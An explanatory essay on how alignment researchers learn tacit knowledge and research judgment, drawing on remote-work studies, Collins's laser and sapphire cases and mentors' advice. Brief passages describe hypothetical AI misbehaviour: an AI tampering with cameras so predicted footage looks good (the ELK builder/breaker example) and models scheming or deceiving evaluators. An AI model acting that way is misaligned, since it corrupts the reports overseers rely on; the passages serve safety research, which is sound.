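# Remote and colocated work, and how alignment researchers acquire tacit expertise

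## Background: alignment research, tacit knowledge and the problem of measuring proximity

Alignment research is the part of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It aims to prevent misalignment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as an AI system's tendency to use its abilities in ways that go against human intentions, values or norms. Researchers train models to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones. They also study the computations inside neural networks that produce an answer (interpretability), build tests for deception and other dangerous behaviour (evaluations), and design ways to keep a model in check even if nobody trusts it (AI control).

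Much of the daily work in alignment research is ordinary machine learning: writing code, running experiments and reading papers. A newcomer can learn most of that from courses and documentation. It is harder to learn which experiment deserves three months of work, or when a result is too good to be true. Research judgment, which researchers often call research taste, is the ability to choose problems, design experiments and weigh results well. Whether people need to be in the same place to pass it on matters in practice because offices, visas and international moves cost money, and a requirement to move excludes people who can't.

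### A young field without an agreed test of success

The field is small and mostly recent. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety, a somewhat wider category that includes alignment, had about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. Of the roughly seventy organisations and research groups in its table, about four in five started in 2020 or later. The headcounts are educated guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and they are probably low. One reader pointed out that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, which would be consistent with a true figure 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 people. Even then, there would be few researchers with a decade of experience for newcomers to learn from.

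Published safety research has grown faster than the field's headcount. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of each year's papers in 2020 (roughly 35) to 6.4% in 2025 (roughly 1,300).

The methods have changed along with the volume. In *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 documented events between 2005 and June 2026, the share of events classed as foundations and strategy (mostly philosophical and mathematical work) fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. The first share rests on nine events, and the recent years were searched more thoroughly, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Better evidence comes from the same project's count of papers on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the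 parts of a neural network compute. That count rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. A textbook written in 2020 would have left out most of what people in that area now do.

Judgment is so important in alignment research because the field changes fast and researchers often cannot find out quickly whether a new method worked. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes "crisp" research tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. Someone who wants to make a model more capable can train it, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. An alignment researcher who wants to know whether a powerful model would act against people if it had the chance cannot safely give it that chance. The researcher instead studies proxies,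 such as honesty tests, measurements of a model's internal activity, and smaller models deliberately trained to misbehave. The researcher then has to judge how much the results show about the powerful model, with no known correct answer to check that judgment against.

Even tasks that look well defined require judgment. A researcher who probes a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read an ambiguous transcript. In fields where hypotheses are easy to test, later experiments correct bad judgments, as when physicists eventually gave up the luminiferous aether. An alignment researcher who wrongly judges a model safe may learn of the mistake only after a company has deployed it. It therefore seems that newcomers cannot rely on trial and error to train their judgment and have to depend more on other people's.

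Silva and Oduro found, however, that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, so the field does not lack measurements. Researchers disagree about what these measurements represent and which are worth making.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how much safety researchers disagree about research proposals. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers scoring each one. Before any discussion, their scores implied the same preference between two proposals 53% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement reached 68% for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence, but it was 49% across all confidence levels, so discussion alone did not increase agreement.

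From transcripts of the discussions, Baig and colleagues traced 17% of disagreements to one person misreading the proposal and 9% to one person not knowing some earlier work, both of which more careful reading would prevent. Another 23% came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, and 21% from different ways of weighing importance, tractability and novelty. The sample was only ten people, and they sometimes scored proposals outside their own specialism, which probably lowered agreement. Still, if experienced people differ this much, part of the judgment a newcomer learns from a mentor may be taste particular to that mentor.

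### Knowledge that people have but cannot tell

Knowledge that cannot be learned from the page is usually called tacit knowledge, an idea from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives the example of riding a bicycle. Someone who knows how to ride cannot necessarily tell anyone how to keep their balance. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi put the point in the phrase that people now quote: "we can know more than we can tell."

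In research, tacit knowledge is knowledge or ability that people pass on through contact but have not put, or cannot put, into words or diagrams. Codified knowledge is written down well enough for a stranger to use. For example, a published training recipe is codified if an outsider can follow it and get the same result. A researcher's hunch that the recipe will fail on a larger model is usually tacit.

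The definition covers two kinds of knowledge. Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has written it down. For example, a group may always rerun a surprising experiment with a new random seed before believing the result, and could easily add that step to a checklist. Other knowledge is hard to put into words, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Better documentation would make distance matter less for the first kind but would do little for the second.

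It is also hard to know in advance what needs writing down. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that builds a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They think a human researcher would be unlikely to do that. Probably no manual warns against such filenames, because hardly anyone would think to mention them until somebody made the mistake.

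Tacit knowledge needs contact between people, and the sociologist Harry Collins documented how much contact it needed among physicists who tried to build lasers. But people can be in contact without being in the same place. Two people who share a screen on a call are in contact, and so, to a lesser degree, are two people who trade comments on a draft.

### What counts as being in the same place

The members of a colocated team all work in the same building or, in some studies, the same city. The members of a distributed team, which some studies call a remote team, work in two or more places. A remote worker works away from the employer's premises, usually at home, and a hybrid worker spends part of their time in an office and part elsewhere. Someone can belong to a distributed team without being a remote worker. If a researcher goes to a London office every day while the rest of the team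 works in San Francisco, the researcher may learn as little from those colleagues as someone at home would.

How researchers define colocation often depends on the data they have. They can compare people in the same room with people down the corridor if they have a seating plan, and they can compare buildings if they have personnel records, but if they have only the addresses on published papers, they usually have to compare cities. Two alignment researchers in different buildings in Berkeley would count as colocated in a study of cities and as separated in a study of buildings.

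Researchers cannot simply pool results from studies that measure proximity at different scales. If the whole benefit of proximity comes from overhearing colleagues and disappears beyond the next room, a study of cities would find little, because it would group people who share a room with people who never meet. If the benefit comes from evening talks that anyone in town can attend, a study comparing two buildings in one town would find nothing, because both groups get the benefit. One study can therefore report a large effect and another none, and both can be right. Duration raises a similar difficulty, since two weeks in a shared house and two years at neighbouring desks both count as time in the same place.

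Economists have a term for much of what people hope to get from proximity. A knowledge spillover is a gain in knowledge that one person gets from another's work without paying for it, as when a researcher hears over lunch that a dataset is faulty and saves a month. The term covers a lot, though, and it helps to separate the routes by which nearness might work:

- Showing: a newcomer watches an experienced researcher find the bug in a training run, including the wrong guesses that would never appear in a write-up.
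- Meeting: two people who would not have thought of emailing each other start talking and discover a common problem.
- Conceiving ideas: people work a half-formed thought into a project together, perhaps at a whiteboard, before either could have written it down.
- Feedback: a quick question gets a quick answer, or a colleague glances at a graph and objects.
- Mentoring: over months, a senior person steers a junior one towards suitable problems and vouches for the junior one to others.

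Distance could affect these quite differently. A week-long retreat may be enough for people to meet and then continue by video call, but it doesn't help with the small questions that come up the following month. All five are also hard to observe. Researchers can't count tacit knowledge as it passes between people, so they count traces it might leave, such as comments on a colleague's code, joint papers, or citations.

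### Why a plain comparison misleads

People enter alignment research by several routes, most of which require them to be in a particular place. Some take a doctorate in a university group. Others join a fellowship. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists MATS and SPAR, which pair newcomers with mentors for a first research project, as well as fellowships and visitor programmes at research institutes. According to *How much technical talent is there?* (2026), MATS has supported several hundred people since 2021, which is a lot for a field of this size. Engineers may move straight into a safety team at an AI company. Some people work independently from wherever they live, supported by savings or a grant.

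Suppose a study finds that alignment researchers who share an office in London or Berkeley do better research than those who work alone at home. Proximity might be the cause, but the two groups might also have differed from the start. Admissions panels and employers chose many of the people in the office, presumably for their promise, and the keenest researchers may also have been the most willing to move. The office group would then have done better wherever it worked. The selection problem is that people choose where and with whom to work, others choose them, and the reasons for those choices also affect the outcome.

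Selection bias can also make remote work look better than it is. A lab may let only its most trusted staff work remotely. Two researchers in distant time zones will accept the inconvenience only if they are unusually well matched, so existing long-distance collaborations may look better than the average collaboration between office neighbours. Controlling for degrees or years of experience helps somewhat, but it cannot do much about differences in research judgment, which selection panels look for and nobody measures well.

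Randomly assigning people to work in the office or remotely would solve the problem, because the two groups would differ only by chance at the start. Such experiments are rare because few people are willing to let chance decide where they live. Researchers instead look for an event, such as an office closure, that changes how close some people are to their colleagues for reasons unrelated to the people themselves. They then often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected group with the change in an unaffected group.

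In an invented example, a lab has two groups of junior researchers. One shares a floor with senior staff, and the other has always worked from other cities. A panel reads both groups' experiment plans without knowing who wrote them, and records the share of each group's plans that it thinks are worth running. Then the lab closes its office and everybody works from home.

| | Year before closure | Year after closure | Change |
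|---|---|---|---|
| Group that lost its office | 50% | 44% | −6 points |
| Group that was always remote | 40% | 42% | +2 points |

Comparing the two groups in the first year would suggest that the office adds 10 points. Following only the office group over time would suggest 6 points, but that ignores a general improvement, perhaps from better tools, that raised the remote group's score by 2. Difference-in-differences subtracts the remote group's change from the office group's, which gives −6 − (+2) = −8. On this estimate, losing the office lowered the office group's score by 8 points.

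The estimate holds only if both groups would have changed by the same amount had the office stayed open, an assumption known as parallel trends. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts over several earlier periods, which supports the assumption without proving it. The assumption is less plausible when other things happen at the same time. The pandemic closed schools as well as offices, so if the office group had more parents of small children, some of the 8 points would be due to childcare.

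This kind of comparison can measure the benefit of quick answers from the next desk, because those stop on the day the office closes. It may miss some of the benefit of learning, because skills last longer. After the closure, the office group still leads by 2 points. This may be because its members are more able, or because they acquired judgment from senior colleagues while sitting beside them. If they did acquire judgment this way, the estimate of 8 points is too low, but we can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

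## Skills that pass only by contact: the laser and sapphire studies

A comparison of two groups, like the one with the closed office, cannot easily show whether people learned something from their neighbours or already knew it. Another approach is to follow one skill from laboratory to laboratory. Harry Collins did this twice with physicists, first for a new kind of laser and later for a measurement on sapphire crystals. Both studies are small but detailed enough to show what the written instructions left out.

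### Copying a laser

The TEA laser (for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure") was a carbon dioxide laser that ran at a much higher gas pressure than earlier ones and so gave more power. A gas laser gets its energy from an electrical discharge, and at high pressure the discharge tends to collapse into a spark. Physicists at a Canadian defence laboratory prevented this by sending very short pulses across the gas instead of along its length. They announced the laser in early 1970, two years after first making it work. It was neither large nor expensive, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

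In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the skill of building the TEA laser reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, by asking at each one who else was working on it. A questionnaire to every physics department in the country, a check of grant applications and a search for papers that cited the original work turned up no others. He toured the laboratories, interviewed their members at length, and later held interviews at the five North American laboratories from which the skill had come. The laser suited this kind of study because a working one could make the wall smoke, so anyone could see whether a laboratory had learned the skill.

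Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser. Four of the twelve links Collins drew between laboratories involved somebody moving for a longer period, for example on a visiting fellowship or a student placement. The others relied on visits and telephone calls. After a first visit, people often went home, failed to get a laser working, and then telephoned or came back.

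Some of the gaps in the literature were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it." The British universities also saw each other as competitors. They did not refuse visitors outright, but some scientists answered only the questions a visitor thought to ask.

Other details were missing because people had not realised that they mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave the example of the lead between a large capacitor and the laser's top electrode. A long lead has a high inductance, so it resists sudden changes in current, and the laser needed very sudden pulses. Physicists who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, as they had seen others do. Those who worked from a circuit diagram, which usually doesn't show how long the wires should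 be, put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead too long, and the device they built looked like a laser but did not lase.

The experts could be wrong about their own lasers, too. One source laboratory gave others the equations for the shape of its electrodes and led them to believe that the machining had to be very precise. A British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had made working electrodes by filing them roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, which also worked. Collins estimated that the laboratories would have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

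Collins heard of two attempts to learn to build the laser from someone who knew all the particulars but had never built one, and both failed. Two cases are not many, but if the same is true in alignment research, a newcomer might learn more about a difficult training run from a junior researcher who has done one than from a senior researcher who has only read about it.

The laser study supports the need for contact less clearly than it seems to. Collins had no comparison group, and eleven of the twelve links grew out of earlier exchanges or some direct or indirect acquaintance. Well-connected laboratories may also have been more skilled or more determined. Collins did not rule out that someone could build the laser from publications or reinvent it. He chose the case to illustrate an argument, and thought it unusually suitable because the field was so new that few physicists had learned the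 relevant skills as students. That makes the field more like alignment research, which is also young, than like most of physics. The physical details are better evidence than the count of links, since the short lead explains why one group succeeded and another failed.

### A measurement that took twenty years to repeat

The sapphire case concerns a crystal's quality factor, or Q, which measures how slowly its vibrations fade after someone sets it ringing. Q is 2π times the energy stored in the vibration divided by the energy lost in each cycle. If the crystal vibrates at frequency *f*, its amplitude falls to about 37% of its starting value after Q/(π*f*) seconds. The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so this decay would take about 53 minutes with a Q of 4 × 10⁸ and about 7 minutes with a Q of 5 × 10⁷. Physicists wanted a very high-Q material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave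 detectors because it would add less noise to the signal.

To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating with an electric field, switches off the field and watches the vibration die away. Energy can leak into the thread, the clamp that holds it or the remaining air, and any leak makes the reading too low.

For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 4 × 10⁸. Physicists at several other universities, including Caltech, Stanford and Glasgow, tried to match this, but before the summer of 1999 none got above about 5 × 10⁷. Some of them doubted the Russian results, and others could not rule out that the Russians had special crystals.

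*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how the Glasgow group finally succeeded. In the summer of 1998, some of its members spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Nobody measured a high Q during either visit. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of suspending it without getting a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they emailed him about the result, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had told them.

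The Glasgow group carried on when a sceptic might have given up, and Checkhov came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire. They spent about 90 hours together in the laboratory, from one Sunday to the next, and in mid-June they measured a Q above 10⁸, which no one in the West had done before. A crystal grown in America gave a similar result, so the Russians' success did not depend on special crystals. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford without any Russian present.

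The Glasgow group came to trust the Russian results about a year before they could reproduce them, and without ever seeing a high Q measured. The Moscow physicists convinced them by working carefully. When Checkhov told them that some change would make a reading worse, they tried it and it did. Collins calls this trust "an essential pre-requisite" for passing on the skill. When a group cannot repeat a result, it has to decide whether to keep trying or to announce that the result is wrong, and the more it believes the result, the longer it will keep trying.

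Some of this account comes from an interview that the Glasgow leader gave after the successful week, so hindsight may have exaggerated the confidence it describes. But the group kept working through months of failure, which is harder to explain by hindsight. There were also reasons to believe the Russians that didn't depend on meeting them. For example, most mistakes in the experiment lower the Q, so it is difficult to get too high a reading by accident.

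The Glasgow leader said the main thing his team had learned was patience. They used to do several runs in a morning and accept the Q if it came out the same each time. Checkhov would spend days making tiny changes before he believed such a number. He also wasted less time on each run. Glasgow had been pumping air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before every measurement. Checkhov pumped for half as long and accepted a worse vacuum until the final measurement. He hung the crystal on a very short thread, which was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. The thread was fine Chinese silk, which he sometimes greased by running it behind his ear.

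In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported repeating the Russian result independently, using a tungsten wire instead of silk. The Glasgow case therefore shows that visits helped one group that was stuck, but not that every group needed them.

Work on lasers and sapphire also differs from much of alignment research in having a clear test of success. Collins told Physics Today that he had planned to compare the laser builders with physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves in the early 1970s. He realised that he could not tell whether any of them had a working detector, because they were still arguing about that, so he could not trace how the skill of building one spread.

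Trust is riskier in alignment research. A sapphire experiment that goes wrong usually gives a disappointing number, but a flawed safety test may give a reassuring one, because a test that fails to find deception gives much the same result as a test of an honest model. An alignment researcher who trusts a careful colleague may therefore persist with a method that works, as the Glasgow group did, or with one that does not.

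### Five kinds of knowledge that a visit can pass on

From the sapphire case and earlier work, Collins distinguished five kinds of knowledge that people can pass on by personal contact:

- Concealed knowledge: the expert keeps a trick secret, or a journal has no room for it. The degree of vacuum in trial runs is the sort of detail that authors leave out.
- Mismatched salience: so many things could matter that the expert and the learner pay attention to different ones. The expert doesn't know what to mention, and the learner doesn't know what to ask. The Moscow group had published a diagram with a very short thread, but readers could easily take it for a rough sketch.
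- Ostensive knowledge: the expert can point to something or demonstrate it but cannot convey it in words or pictures. One Glasgow physicist judged the right amount of grease by looking at the band it left on the crystal.
- Unrecognised knowledge: the expert does something important without realising that it is important, and a visitor picks up the habit without either of them noticing. Collins thought that this applied to some of what the Glasgow group learned about threads and clamps.
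- Uncognizable knowledge: people can do something without knowing how they do it, as when they form sentences in their native language. Others can learn it only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Collins found none of this in the sapphire case, because both groups already shared the language of experimental physics.

Collins describes four ways in which difficult skills can become routine. People who work together notice what they had left unsaid to each other. Scientists come to understand an experiment better, realise what they had been doing, and write it down. A skill may also spread from person to person until most of a community has it, even if no one can explain it. Or somebody can build the difficult part into a device, so that users no longer need the skill. Machine learning depends heavily on such tools. For example, a researcher who trains a model with a standard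 software library does not need to know how its developers chose the default settings.

Collins's five kinds of knowledge can help to work out what a newcomer would miss by working remotely, although he did not study machine learning. Suppose the newcomer wants to repeat an experiment with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and is supposed to detect deceptive answers. The table gives one example of each kind of knowledge and the forms of contact that could pass it on. The entries are inferences from Collins's definitions, not research findings.

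| Kind of knowledge, with an example | Paper | Shared code | Screen share | Recorded session | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed: the authors tried thirty settings and reported the best | Yes, if they are willing | Yes, if they include the failed runs | Yes, if they open the logs | Only what they choose to record | Yes, if they are willing; harder to hide |
| Mismatched salience: the result depends on which word's activity the probe reads | Only if the authors think to stress it | The setting, but not its importance | Yes, if each watches the other work | Partly; the expert cannot see the learner's mistake | Yes |
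| Ostensive: what a suspicious training curve looks like | Partly, with many examples | Very little | Yes | Yes, with enough examples | Yes |
| Unrecognised: the expert always reads some raw answers before looking at the score | No | Only habits built into the code | Some, on long calls | Some, if it is long and unedited | Yes, over time |
| Uncognizable: fluency in how the field thinks about a problem | No | No | Perhaps, over months | Very little, since the learner cannot take part | Yes, over months |

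Screen sharing works better in machine learning than it would have in Glasgow, because a training curve looks the same on both screens, while a film of grease is hard to judge over a video call. Distance should therefore matter less for ostensive knowledge in machine learning than in experimental physics.

Shared code is also useful because software is much easier to copy exactly than a laser. One British group built what they believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work and gave up. If a programmer chose an important setting without thinking about it, anyone who runs the code gets that setting too. But a newcomer may lose it when they write their own version for a different model, because they don't know it was important.

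Somebody usually has to decide to start a screen share. An expert will do that for things that seem worth showing, and unrecognised knowledge by definition does not. Two people at neighbouring desks see each other's habits without planning to. They could get much of the same effect at a distance by keeping a call open all day while they work, but a weekly one-hour meeting would take almost two years to add up to the 90 hours that Checkhov and the Glasgow group spent together in a week. Part of the apparent benefit of sharing a room therefore probably comes from spending many hours together on the same problem.

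Remote contact may also work better after people have met. In the sapphire case, Checkhov needed only an email to explain why one crystal had failed, but the group believed him because they had already worked with him. Collins said in 2021 that remote conferences worked reasonably well among people who already knew each other, and that science still depends on trust developed face to face. He had begun surveying researchers about this during the pandemic but had only a small sample by then, so his view is closer to an informed opinion than a result.

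### Unwritten or impossible to write?

Some of what Checkhov taught the Glasgow group might have fitted into a published paper. Collins proposed that experimenters should report how difficult an experiment was, as well as how they did it. In his invented example, a group needed 17 months and about 165 runs to get its first result, and now needs around seven two-hour runs for a new sample. A reader would then know not to give up after a week. An alignment researcher could just as easily report how many training runs failed before one worked, and how often the method still fails.

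The economists Cowan, David and Foray argued in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000) that researchers used the word "tacit" too freely, often for knowledge that people could write down but had not. In their view, whether anybody writes it down depends on the costs and benefits they expect. The laser seems to fit this account quite well. "Keep the leads short" is easy to write down, and the physicists who published first had good reasons not to help their competitors.

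Kimble sets out the argument in detail in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*. The argument centres on what Cowan and colleagues call a codebook, an agreed set of terms and rules that people need to write knowledge down and understand what others have written. Creating a codebook is expensive in a new field because people first have to develop the concepts and vocabulary. Keeping it up to date also costs money, most of all when the field changes quickly. On this view, alignment researchers may leave a lot unwritten simply because much of it would be out of date within a year.

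Cowan and colleagues also describe a "displaced" codebook, meaning textbooks and manuals that a group knows so well that its members never open them. An outsider who watches them work would conclude that their skill is tacit. Bartholomaei (2005), in *To Know is to Be*, notes that a group's jargon can add to this impression. A visitor to an alignment team could make the same mistake, because some of what looks like intuition about experiments may be in a well-known paper that the visitor has not read. In that case, the visitor could learn it from a good reading list instead of moving to another city.

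This objection works better for some of Collins's five kinds than for others. Money and effort can overcome concealment. They do less for mismatched salience and unrecognised knowledge, because people can't decide whether to write something down if they don't know that they know it, or that it matters. Before someone worked out why the copied lasers failed, "keep the leads short" was one of hundreds of true statements about a working laser, and nobody had a reason to choose it. Once a visitor has copied the laser successfully and another group has failed, the important detail is easier to find. Contact may therefore be needed before documentation becomes possible.

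Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, objected that the economists had not separated knowledge about the world from skills such as riding a bicycle. They also argued that people can rarely write down a whole body of knowledge without losing something, and that doing so is not always progress. Kimble gives the example of Xerox, whose early efforts to manage knowledge concentrated on how the company thought its work should be done and left out what employees had learned in practice, which later turned out to be vital.

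A more philosophical reply is that a reader needs some knowledge to understand a codebook. If that knowledge is in another codebook, the reader needs more knowledge to understand that one, so at some point the reader must be able to understand a codebook without the help of another. Polanyi had similarly argued that words, formulas and maps mean nothing without the tacit knowledge of the person who uses them. Kimble takes this to mean that one cannot draw a line between the knowledge to write down and the knowledge to leave tacit. That seems too strong as practical advice. No document can teach someone who lacks all the background, but most newcomers to alignment research already know how to program and read papers, and a note about a faulty setting can save them a week.

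In *The "codification debate" revisited*, Balconi, Pozzali and Viale (2007) thought that the debate had reached an impasse and that whether tacit knowledge can be written down depends on its type. This fits the sapphire case, where the Glasgow group could have learned from written instructions to use a shorter thread, but not exactly how much grease to use.

Evidence from industry suggests that writing more down changes which skills remain tacit. *Tacitness, codification of technological knowledge and the organisation of industry* (Balconi, 2002) examines the steel, semiconductor and mechanical industries after firms had spent two decades codifying much of their technical knowledge. Tacit knowledge was still crucial, but people now used it mainly to solve problems and interpret data. If alignment research develops the same way, better papers and shared code will make experiments easier to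 run from anywhere, but newcomers will still have to learn from other people how to interpret the results.

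## What research judgment in alignment consists of and how it is learned

Several alignment researchers have written advice on how to learn the part of the job that papers and code leave out. They draw on their own careers and the trainees they have supervised, and none of them tested the advice in an experiment. But they have watched newcomers improve at research or fail to, while psychologists who study expertise have mostly observed people in other professions.

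### Four components and a shortage of data

In 2025, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the most detailed account of research taste, which he defines as the intuitions and judgment that guide any open-ended decision in a project. Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) uses the term more narrowly, for the ability to choose good problems. Nanda thinks a researcher also needs taste to tell an interesting anomaly from noise, to design an experiment that separates two hypotheses, and to decide which finding a paper should be about.

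Nanda divides taste into four components. One is intuition, the quick feeling that a direction is promising or a result is suspicious. He gets excited by unexpected structure in data, and uneasy about a beautiful hypothesis that he wants to believe but isn't sure of. When he is uneasy, he asks what flaw might be causing it, works out what that flaw would predict, and designs an experiment to check.

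A conceptual framework is the explicit knowledge that a researcher can check such feelings against. In interpretability, it covers how a transformer (the kind of neural network behind most language models) processes text and what each technique for studying transformers can show. Someone with a good framework can explain why a plan feels wrong, and can sometimes overrule the feeling.

The strategic view is a sense of which problems matter, what people have already tried and what would count as new. For Nanda, the main question is which work would make advanced AI safer.

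Conviction, the confidence to keep going after setbacks, is an odd part of research judgment because it can make that judgment worse. Nanda says people usually acquire it long before their intuitions are any good. He often mentors people who are too attached to a flawed idea, and he finds that seeing a few exciting ideas fail helps them. His ideal is to work confidently but stop regularly to ask whether the project still deserves that confidence.

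Nanda thinks people can learn the framework and the strategic view fairly directly, from papers and from talking to experts. Intuition is harder, and he compares learning it to training a neural network, which starts with poor guesses and improves as it sees more examples. A newcomer's intuition improves the same way, but research supplies very few examples. Doing one's own research resembles reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and occasionally gets a reward, while a mentor's advice resembles supervised learning, in which every example comes with an answer. Published papers are a ready-made but biased dataset, because researchers seldom publish their failures.

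How fast someone learns therefore depends on how soon they find out whether their decisions were right. A researcher who fixes a bug or plots a result may know within minutes or days. For a choice of problem, it can take months or years, because the researcher has to do the project first and then find out whether the result holds up and is useful. Even then the answer is ambiguous, because the project may have failed through bad luck or poor execution, and nobody finds out what the rejected alternative would have produced. A researcher who runs an experiment every working night sees about 250 results a year, while one who finishes a project every four months gets feedback on their choice of problem three times a year.

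### Getting more feedback, with and without a mentor

The writer L Rudolf L interviewed Nanda and other researchers for a 2024 account in which he explains why a small advantage in judgment matters so much. If a proof takes four steps, someone who picks the right move 80% of the time at each step succeeds in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of attempts, while someone who does so 60% of the time succeeds in only 13%. When Rudolf got stuck on the mathematics in his master's thesis, an hour with a PhD student got him further than several hours alone, and a professor then took fifteen minutes to find something that worked.

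Rudolf and Olah both suggest asking a mentor to rate research ideas before anyone tries them. In Olah's version, the trainee lists ideas, the mentor scores each from 1 to 10, and they discuss the scores they still disagree on after some thought. Rudolf calculates that this is about 7,000 times faster than testing the ideas, because a mentor can comment on ten ideas in an hour while a big experiment might take a month. He counts every hour of the month, and with only working hours the ratio would be nearer 1,600. Both figures would hold only if a mentor's opinion were worth as much as an experimental result, and Rudolf and Olah both say it is worth less. The exercise probably still speeds up learning a great deal, but nobody knows by how much.

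Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic who supervises many trainees from outside the company, puts more weight on speed. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), he lists what his strong collaborators do well. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70%, and setting the project's direction for only 20%. He advises trainees to keep frequent experiments under about 16 hours, so they can run one overnight, read the result in the morning and spend the day preparing the next. He thinks most people can do well on his criteria after 6 to 18 months of practice.

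A reader of Perez's tips has since asked whether implementation speed still matters so much, now that anyone with an AI agent can quickly run a batch of experiments. The reader thinks the hard part is now keeping the right direction and recognising useful results. If so, more of the job consists of decisions for which feedback is slow. Perez had already said in the interview *How I select alignment research projects* (2024) that junior researchers should not expect to do well by simply following promising results, unless a mentor gives them a good direction or comments on the one they chose.

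Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a kind of practice that needs neither a mentor nor a computer. He proposes a method for aligning an AI system and then looks for a plausible story in which it fails. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* presents this as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". For example, the builder suggests having an AI predict what cameras would record after each possible plan and having people rate the predicted footage. The breaker replies that the AI might find a plan that tampers with the cameras so the footage looks good whatever happens. The builder then has to propose something better.

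The breaker can be wrong too. Christiano once thought of a failure in which an AI simulates the world in terms of atoms, then realised this was impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He revised the story to remove the contradiction, and the proposal still failed. Abram Demski writes in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that the game is close to ordinary philosophical method and works best when the players cooperate. Someone who plays both sides has to decide alone whether a failure story is plausible, which also takes judgment. But a good counterexample is much easier to recognise than to think of, so a researcher may need only a stranger's comment on a draft.

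| | Practice alone | Practice that needs other people |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda | Write down predictions, keep a research log, guess a paper's results before reading them | Predict and question a mentor's advice; exchange criticism with peers |
| Olah | Watch what happens when others try ideas you also had; read the history of science | Have a mentor rate ideas; interview researchers about how they choose problems |
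| Perez | Run many quick experiments and decide what to try next | Get help with the overall direction; learn to anticipate a mentor's criticism |
| Christiano | Look for failure stories; prove things and implement algorithms; form views on the main questions | Some guidance on machine learning experiments, if possible |
| Rudolf | Test your own ideas; design an experiment from a paper's introduction before reading its methods | Have a mentor rate ideas; go through peer review |

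The five largely agree that people learn judgment by making decisions and seeing how they turn out, and that reflection helps them learn more from each one. Christiano, in *AMA* (2021), an online question-and-answer session, suggested setting aside 5 to 10% of working time for activities such as post-mortems. Their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent opinions would be, since Rudolf interviewed Nanda and recommends Olah's exercises. They disagree about reading. Perez thinks that papers usually teach less than one's own experiments, with exceptions for new projects and closely related work. Christiano told newcomers that they might as well read nearly everything published on alignment. That was possible in 2021, but few people could read all the safety papers that appear now.

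Much of this practice does not depend on where the trainee lives. With outside collaborators, Perez usually holds a weekly meeting, asks for an update in a chat channel after each full day of work, and takes calls whenever someone books one. He says people book too few. He also warns that if a message leaves out one or two details of an experiment, he may be unable to interpret it, and another 12 hours may pass before he sees the clarification.

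### Predicting what the mentor will say

Nanda and Perez both recommend learning to predict a mentor's response. Perez thinks the main thing a trainee can get from mentorship is a strong mental model of what the mentor would say. Nanda adds that the trainee should predict the answer before asking.

In a hypothetical example, a trainee trains a probe to tell a language model's true answers from its false ones. The probe is right 91% of the time on new English questions. She then tries it on 200 answers in French, half of them true, and it is right only 34% of the time. Guessing would score between 43% and 57% in about 95% of such tests, so the French result is unlikely to be bad luck.

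Before the meeting, she writes down what she would do next and what she thinks her mentor will say. For both, she writes that the probe does not carry over to French, so she should collect French examples and retrain it.

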